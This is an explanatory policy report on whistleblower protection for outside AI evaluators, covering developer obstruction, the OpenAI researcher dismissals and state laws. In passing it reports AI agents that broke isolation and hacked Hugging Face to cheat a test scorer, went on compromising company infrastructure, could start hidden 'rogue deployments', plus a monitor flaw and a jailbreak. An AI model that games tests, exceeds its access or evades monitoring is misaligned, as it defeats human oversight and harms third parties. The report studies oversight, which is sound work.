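# Protected reporting channels for AI evaluators, and penalties for companies that obstruct or retaliate

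## Evaluators, developers and what a protected channel is

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. The developer, the company that trains the models, decides what the evaluator may see and how long the evaluation lasts, and often has a say in what becomes public. A reporting channel is a designated way to report wrongdoing, with someone who must receive the report and rules on what happens next. The channel is protected if the law forbids the developer from punishing people for using it.

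Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have operated under laws of this kind for decades. The issue became urgent for AI in the autumn of 2026, when developers began letting evaluators work inside their offices and OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over their dealings with one evaluator.

### What evaluators do and who they are

An evaluator typically gives a model questions or staged situations and analyses its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as skill at hacking or at the biology behind a weapon. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and some examine the developer's safety procedures instead of the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a cycle of tests and fixes that leads up to a decision on release. If a model is good at hacking, the developer can make it refuse hacking requests from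 the public, and if it lies, the developer can disclose this or postpone the launch. Because findings can cost a developer money, it has reason to care who conducts the evaluation.

AI evaluation is a young science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about situations outside the test. He also said evaluations have provided fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

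Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR he estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems. When developers came under pressure over safety in 2026, they turned to a handful of these organisations, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) highlights three. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI systems can do on their own and investigates incidents in which they have misbehaved. Apollo Research tests models for deception. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the evaluators' industry group. Other evaluators specialise, such as SecureBio in biology. Commercial firms have also entered the field, notably Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture.

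Governments also run their own evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US center, a unit of the Commerce Department, will test early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI under an agreement reported in GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Ten such institutes belong to an international network, but they do not have equal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models, while Kenya's institute contributed translation, annotation and later task design.

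### From finished models to work inside the company

Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In 2025, OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model, in an answer printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still defined third-party assessments as evaluations that test frontier models, the most capable ones, and confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims.

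Testing only the finished product misses a good deal, because developers use their strongest models internally, sometimes long before anyone outside can. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued that even a model that is never released can lead to harm. They wanted outsiders to examine the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, with deep access to non-public information. METR tried something close to this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company shared its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running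 without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, citing this attack and the speed of recent progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. Under Amodei's plan, the team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's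 *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Embedded evaluators have a less secure position because, for now, they are there only with the developer's permission, whereas a bank supervisor works for a regulator and cannot be removed by the bank.

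The White House gave the idea its backing on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed a voluntary accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia and with Elon Musk, whose developer xAI is now part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control in it:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
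- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal weight. The accord's gaps matter more to evaluators than its promises, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) identified the main ones: the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. It was still a change of direction for an administration whose officials had distrusted the evaluators' politics. According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger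 safety measures*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

Embedding began within weeks. Anthropic had already named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work, and on 15 October it announced that a METR team had started. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. By the end of November, Amodei (2026) had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include embedded evaluators.

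### Why the evaluator depends on the developer

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, which means holding no equity in the company it evaluates and not depending on that company financially or operationally. Financial independence is achievable, but operational independence is much harder because nobody can examine an unreleased model without the consent of the company that has it.

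Money is the most visible tie. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentioned this relationship alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR takes no payment from developers, but it has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Adan and colleagues assess this kind of dependence by whether the provider can withdraw the resource at its discretion. They count a philanthropic grant as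 under the evaluator's control while the funding lasts, and credits from a provider as only partly under its control. By that test, METR controls its budget but depends on developers for its access.

The developer also decides how long evaluators get with a model. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and narrowed its work to fit, but received only four. The evaluators' own voluntary standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

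Government evaluators have only somewhat more access than other outside evaluators. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

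All this makes retaliation easy. Instead of suing an evaluator that displeases it, a developer can let the agreement lapse, give the next job to someone else or offer three days where it used to offer ten. It might do any of these for innocent reasons, so an outsider would struggle to recognize retaliation. In METR's spring pilot, the companies could even withdraw partway through without the public learning of it. In October, developers and evaluators discussed a precaution that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That would make losing a developer's work even more damaging to an evaluator.

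Evaluators often hold back without the developer doing anything. METR wrote of its pilot that the need for good relations had affected which redactions it contested (a redaction removes information from a report before publication), and that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim. It added that those claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions, and it stands by the report. There is no reason to think it hid a danger. But METR is well funded and unusually candid, and it adjusted its conduct without being threatened. A smaller evaluator would presumably adjust more.

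METR also has some leverage. Anthropic has named it publicly and could hardly expel it without raising awkward questions, and few organisations could replace it. METR also kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred. It used that right in November, when it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. But reputation best protects well-known evaluators, and it gives individual staff members almost no protection.

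The law has so far done little to reduce the imbalance of power between developers and evaluators. NPR found no legal mandate for outside evaluation, and reported that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. Illinois is a partial exception. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes SB 315, a state law of July 2026 that will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. Those developers will still hire their own auditors.

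### Reports of danger and reports of obstruction

Interference is an act by a developer that prevents an evaluation, distorts its result or keeps the result from those meant to have it. For example, a developer interferes if it promises an evaluator the same model its own engineers use, supplies a weaker version and lets the evaluator publish a reassuring report. Many difficulties that evaluators face are not interference. A redaction that both sides agreed to in advance is not interference merely because it is large, and the UK institute's trouble with GPT-5.5 does not by itself show that OpenAI did anything to cause it.

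Retaliation is harm done to a person or organisation because it reported something or took part in an inquiry. The hardest part to prove is usually the reason for the harm, since a developer can nearly always offer another one. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, who receives it and whether the reporter reasonably believed it. A mistaken belief can still be reasonable if someone with the same knowledge could sensibly have held it.

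A law that protects only warnings of danger, such as a report that a model could help build a biological weapon, could leave people who report obstruction unprotected. Suppose someone reports that the developer swapped the model before the test. Whether that report is true does not depend on whether the model is dangerous. The reporter needs to know what the developer promised and what it delivered, but does not have to prove what the model might do in the world.

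Evaluators are also badly placed to detect obstruction themselves. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out serious deception by the audited company. They put the best current practice at the first level and judge the top two not yet feasible. Until that changes, people are most likely to learn of a swapped model from someone who knows about it and speaks up.

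### Three possible reporters

Three parties might do so in the invented case of the swapped model, and their positions differ enough to be worth following throughout this report.

The contact is the developer's employee who arranges the evaluator's access, answers its questions and passes it documents. She saw the instruction to send the weaker version. She has the best evidence of the three and faces the most obvious risk, because the developer can quickly fire her.

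A researcher at a nonprofit evaluator that takes no money from the developer might notice that the model he tested performs worse than the one the developer's engineers mention in internal messages. The developer cannot dismiss him, because it never employed him, but it can cancel his access, ask his employer to take him off the project or accuse him of breaching confidentiality. His employer may give way to save its wider relationship with the developer.

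The evaluator organisation no longer trusts a report that carries its name. It cannot be fired as an employee can, but it could lose its access agreement, which is up for renewal in the spring. This contract sets what the organisation may see, do, keep and publish.

A working regime has to do several things for these three, and failing at any one can undo the rest. The law must cover each of them, which is easiest for the contact and hardest for the organisation. They need a recipient with the authority to demand the developer's records, because a complaint sent only to the developer's managers may go to the people who ordered the swap. The regime also needs an anti-gag rule, which forbids using contracts or threats to discourage reports to an authority. If the contact loses her post a month after reporting, she needs a standard of proof she can meet without access to her managers' private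 reasons, and a remedy that restores what she lost. The equivalent remedy for the organisation would be renewed access, which a court may find harder to order than back pay. The developer must also face a penalty for the swap itself, because compensation for one employee is small compared with the revenue from a launch that an honest evaluation might have delayed.

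## How evaluations are obstructed and evaluators punished

A developer can obstruct an evaluation at any point from the first request for access to months after the report is published. The timing affects how easily anyone can prove it, since refusing access leaves at least an email, while the evaluator may not notice if the developer quietly changes the model before the test. Obstruction is mostly interference up to publication and mostly retaliation afterwards. Dismissing an employee who helped an evaluator can be both, because it punishes the employee and leaves the next evaluator with one fewer person to ask.

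Most of the public cases are ambiguous, and for several kinds of obstruction nobody has documented an AI case at all.

### Before testing: refused or narrowed access

A developer that wants to avoid an awkward finding can refuse access or agree only to an evaluation too narrow to produce it. Refusals seldom become public because there is no evaluation to report on. Narrowing leaves more evidence, and the best record of it comes from an investigation that the evaluator itself praised.

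In August 2026 METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report on its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees had spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. According to the report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer of their hacking test worked so that they could cheat it.

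METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Agents went on compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, but this was out of scope. The investigators could examine what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions, but not whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. METR had called for outside experts to have much more access, including the ability to run the models involved and to analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

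OpenAI had explanations for some of this. It told METR that the start date was when a model first gained administrator access to its software repository, and the end date was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. It had encrypted the main model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers as well. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after the planned two days on site, and on the last visit it gave them a much fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

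*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried in Hindustan Times, describes disagreement inside OpenAI about the scope. It reports that Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for safety research, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, argued that METR would not get enough access. US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman in a letter on 9 September whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and whether they had seen logs for the whole operation.

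Judging by the public evidence, METR's investigation was narrow but not obstructed. METR knew the limits when it agreed to them and published them in detail. But a narrow scope can still mislead people who read only the headline findings. Blumenthal noted that after the report appeared, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. METR's findings could all be correct and still leave the public with an incomplete idea of how far the agents had gone.

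### During testing: time, altered models and silent staff

Companies can easily cut the time evaluators get and easily excuse doing so. SecureBio's lost day with Astra is a small documented case. METR's August work shows how haste can lower the quality of an investigation. The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them very long, and could not read them all in six days, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining, and that it made mistakes the investigators did not catch for some time. METR also said it could not have covered so much material so quickly without AI. With more days, people could have done more of the reading.

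Nobody has documented an AI developer secretly giving a safety evaluator a weaker or better-behaved model than it had promised. The closest public case involved LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick there that differed from the one it released. Meta had labelled the version experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. The ranking was a matter of prestige, and no safety finding depended on it. The lack of a worse case is only mildly reassuring, because evaluators are poorly equipped to detect a swapped model.

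A company can also change a model for good reasons after an evaluator has tested it, leaving the evaluator unable to check the new version properly. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute had found the model exceptionally capable at hacking. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Its safeguards were especially important because OpenAI was about to offer a version to the public, whereas Anthropic had limited its comparable Mythos model to selected users. After the institute broke the safeguards, OpenAI changed them. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. The institute could not properly check the final configuration itself, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word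 that the new safeguards worked.

This could have happened because of a technical fault, a tight launch schedule, or somebody's preference not to risk a second failure. Telling these apart would require knowing when OpenAI supplied the final configuration, whether the institute asked for more time, and how firm the launch date was. Whatever the reason, the safety problem is that a fix no independent tester has checked may not work.

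Evaluators also depend on conversations with employees, which a developer can control without changing the model. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November terms for embedded evaluators require Apollo Research to involve the company before having substantive conversations with employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI said evaluators can ask to speak to others. Such a rule helps protect confidential information. It would also deter the contact in the hypothetical case of the swapped model, because she would have to identify herself to the company before telling the evaluator what she saw. There is no documented case of an AI developer ordering staff to lie to an evaluator or to hide a specific fact from one.

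### At publication: redaction and delay

Developers usually review what an evaluator wants to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post (METR, 2026). Lawyers and security staff can judge whether a sentence reveals a secret, but a communications department protects the company's reputation, so its approval is harder to justify on grounds of confidentiality.

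A developer can redact a report heavily without hiding anything important. For the August report, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR begins such reports with a statement on whether the developer removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. In both the August report and the report on its spring pilot, METR stated that nothing important was missing except where noted.

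METR and Redwood had less freedom when they reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. They gave the company a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators did publish unfavourable findings, including a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, but readers of the summary cannot tell how much is missing. Both groups said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

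The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Ordinary drafting and security repairs could explain the gap. Nobody has documented an AI developer delaying an evaluator's report until after a launch, though a developer with a right to review the report and no deadline could easily do so.

### Afterwards: closed accounts and lawsuits

The clearest cases of action against outside researchers come from social media, where companies opposed scrutiny of their platforms by academics and campaigners. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Its researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, could then check Facebook's public archive of political ads. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that they stop. In August 2021 it disabled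 their accounts, which also cut off their access to the archive and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking what spreads on the platform.

Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy to comply with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Privacy was a real concern for Facebook after a major data scandal, but the company had presented a choice as a legal duty. Only the FTC, which had issued the order, could correct this with authority.

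In July 2023, X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit that had published reports about hate speech on the platform after Elon Musk bought it. In *X Corp. v. CCDH*, the company accused the nonprofit of breaching its terms of service by collecting posts automatically and of gaining improper access to data held by an analytics firm. It sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost. X did not sue for defamation, so it would not have had to argue that the reports were false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing the defendants for their speech, and X appealed. CCDH still had to pay for a defence against a much richer opponent, and a small evaluator might well drop a report to avoid the same expense.

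At least one AI company has closed the account of someone who exposed its model's faults. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that Midjourney banned him after he posted his first results, and again after he opened a new account and posted more. Southen was easy to ban because he was an ordinary subscriber with no access agreement.

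For evaluators who do have agreements, there is no publicly documented case of an AI developer suing over their findings, or ending their access or letting their contracts lapse as punishment. METR's experience so far is evidence against such retaliation. OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November 2026, after METR had published two unflattering accounts of the company's systems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

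The most serious recent allegation comes from people who worked at OpenAI. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, almost exactly the same job as the contact's in the invented case.

Balesni had also helped investigate the attack. Much of his work concerned monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Before joining OpenAI, he and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the subject, which Wang co-authored. Wang was better known for "pacing", her word for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that used the term,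 according to the NPR report in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

During the summer, the researchers worried that developers would adopt designs that let models reason longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written their own version. He told the Journal that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Meanwhile, Korbak was corresponding with Greenblatt about the Hugging Face logs, partly on OpenAI's internal messaging system and partly on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

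On 1 September the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

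The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. He later told the Journal that OpenAI had objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels". Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he took this as an accusation of leaking. Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove that access. She said that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.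 Greenblatt denies leaking any to *The Information*.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was.

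Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to Greenblatt and that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether any secret left the company, whether the rules were clear and why OpenAI acted.

The day before OpenAI's statement, the three had published a letter to its safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it, to make sure its most advanced models can still be monitored, and to continue supporting open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. In a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, they also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter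 also said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations, though Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

The letter warned that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Korbak later said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance, and no current employee has publicly confirmed or refuted it. It is still plausible, because even employees who believed OpenAI's account would have reason to be careful. Korbak lost a job that consisted partly of talking to evaluators,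 and he says he never learned which conversation was the problem.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. In April 2024 it reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which act it was firing him for, but he also says the leak was a pretext and the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board.

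The researchers' most concrete fear, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to push METR out, has not come true. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reported that California had sued OpenAI that week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. METR has hired Greenblatt.

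On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave the company until 13 November to reply, but such a letter cannot compel an answer.

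### What would settle the dispute

OpenAI's written rules as they stood in August would show whether it had forbidden staff to use Signal with METR's contractors. Any message authorising Balesni to speak to Greenblatt would show what he was free to discuss. The company's investigation file should contain any evidence that a confidential fact reached an outsider, and someone could compare that fact with what *The Information* printed. The disappearing messages make this harder for both sides, because proof of a leak, or proof that there was none, may have been lost with them.

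Comparing the three with other employees might reveal more. Korbak says that disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley. If employees who had not criticised anyone also used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated these three differently. Its account would be much more credible if it had dismissed such employees for the same conduct. The timing also matters, especially whether managers wanted one of the three gone before the leak inquiry began, for instance while Korbak was arguing that METR should have more access.

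OpenAI could also have found real violations and treated them more harshly because it considered the people involved troublesome. Its motives matter to evaluators even if no whistleblower law covers the three researchers, because evaluators rely on employees being willing to talk.

### Telling a legitimate limit from interference

Developers have good reasons to restrict evaluators. A published description of a working jailbreak would help criminals, and an account of how a company guards its models would help thieves. Evaluators who move between developers could also carry trade secrets to a rival. Even Anthropic, which has told its employees to share information with the embedded METR team, excludes some categories, such as model architectures, because it thinks the risk of leaks is too high. Customer data belongs to people who never agreed to take part, so a developer that lets outsiders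 read private conversations could break its promises to users, and perhaps privacy law.

All these reasons are also convenient excuses, as Facebook's appeal to privacy demonstrated. Five questions help to separate the two:

- Did the developer set the limit before it knew the results, and did it then deliver what it had agreed to?
- Can it name the kind of information it is protecting and the harm that disclosure would cause?
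- Would a narrower measure protect that information equally well, such as a paraphrase, removal of customers' names or inspection on the company's premises?
- Would it impose the same limit if the finding were favourable?
- Can the evaluator tell readers that the limit exists and how it affects the conclusions?

A developer that suppresses a finding because it is unfavourable is interfering, even if the contract allows it. A bad answer to one of the other questions is a reason to demand an explanation. Some access agreements already include part of this test. Apollo's November terms, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, prohibit redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable and let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

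METR's August investigation does fairly well. OpenAI and METR agreed on the scope in advance, METR could describe it publicly, and OpenAI had locked its own researchers out of the main model too. The thirty-excerpt cap looks arbitrary, but paraphrasing reduced its effect. The investigation's weakest point is that it excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which was probably as embarrassing as anything METR examined. Protecting secrets might have justified withholding some records of the compromise, but it is harder to see why it would justify leaving out the whole episode.

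The July pilot does worse on openness because the evaluators could not disclose redactions, though they had accepted this restriction beforehand and told readers about it. SecureBio's missing day was a failure of delivery, for which an outage would be a better excuse than a launch date. Even if the developer in the invented case sent the weaker model to protect a trade secret, it could have told the evaluator that the model was different and still kept the secret.

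## Who the law protects, and where evaluators fall outside it

A covered person is someone a whistleblower law protects. Under most of these laws, that means an employee of the company accused of wrongdoing, because lawmakers were thinking of workers who might lose their jobs. In the invented case, the contact is such an employee but the researcher and the evaluator organisation are not, and American law gives them almost no protection against the developer.

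To be protected, a report must also concern a subject the law lists, usually lawbreaking or a serious danger to the public. Cheating on an evaluation that the developer had no duty to allow may not be on that list, so even someone who meets the law's other requirements could be unprotected when reporting it.

### California

Most developers of the strongest models have their headquarters in California, so its laws matter most. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers in every industry from punishing employees who report a violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the section does not protect contractors, or employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

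SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has partly closed the second gap since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with additional requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw prints in full, protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

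The law defines both terms narrowly. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

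Other employees can still report breaches of SB 53 under section 1102.5. This route is more useful for reporting obstruction, because the act forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk and requires them to follow their published safety frameworks.

San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the bill covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to employees in risk roles, although an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too. The final text covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, as well as breaches of the transparency rules, so the article goes too far in claiming that employees generally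 have protection only once harm has occurred.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, whether they make a report or help a government investigation. The wording leaves some room to disagree. The ban on retaliation applies to a "frontier developer", not an "employer", and the definition of a covered employee does not explicitly require the employee to work for the developer, so it arguably includes a researcher whose job at an evaluator is to assess risks. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* similarly suggests that a good lawyer could argue the act covers certain contractors. But a court would probably agree with the institute, because the section is in the Labor Code, which mainly governs employers and their own staff, and legislators deliberately removed contractors from the bill.

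### Laws on auditors in New York, Illinois and California

New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. An earlier version protected employees, contractors and subcontractors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal of these protections to this year's rewrite of the act, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says they were removed earlier, during the bill's passage. Employees and contractors in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking and of substantial and specific dangers to the public.

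Illinois regulates audits more fully than it protects auditors. SB 315, the state's audit law, takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law's whistleblower protections as covering employees, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a covered employee almost exactly as California does. From 2028, large developers must give their auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the annual compliance audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish, and may not make an auditor's pay depend on the result. But the audit provisions do not stop developers from replacing an auditor whose last report they disliked.

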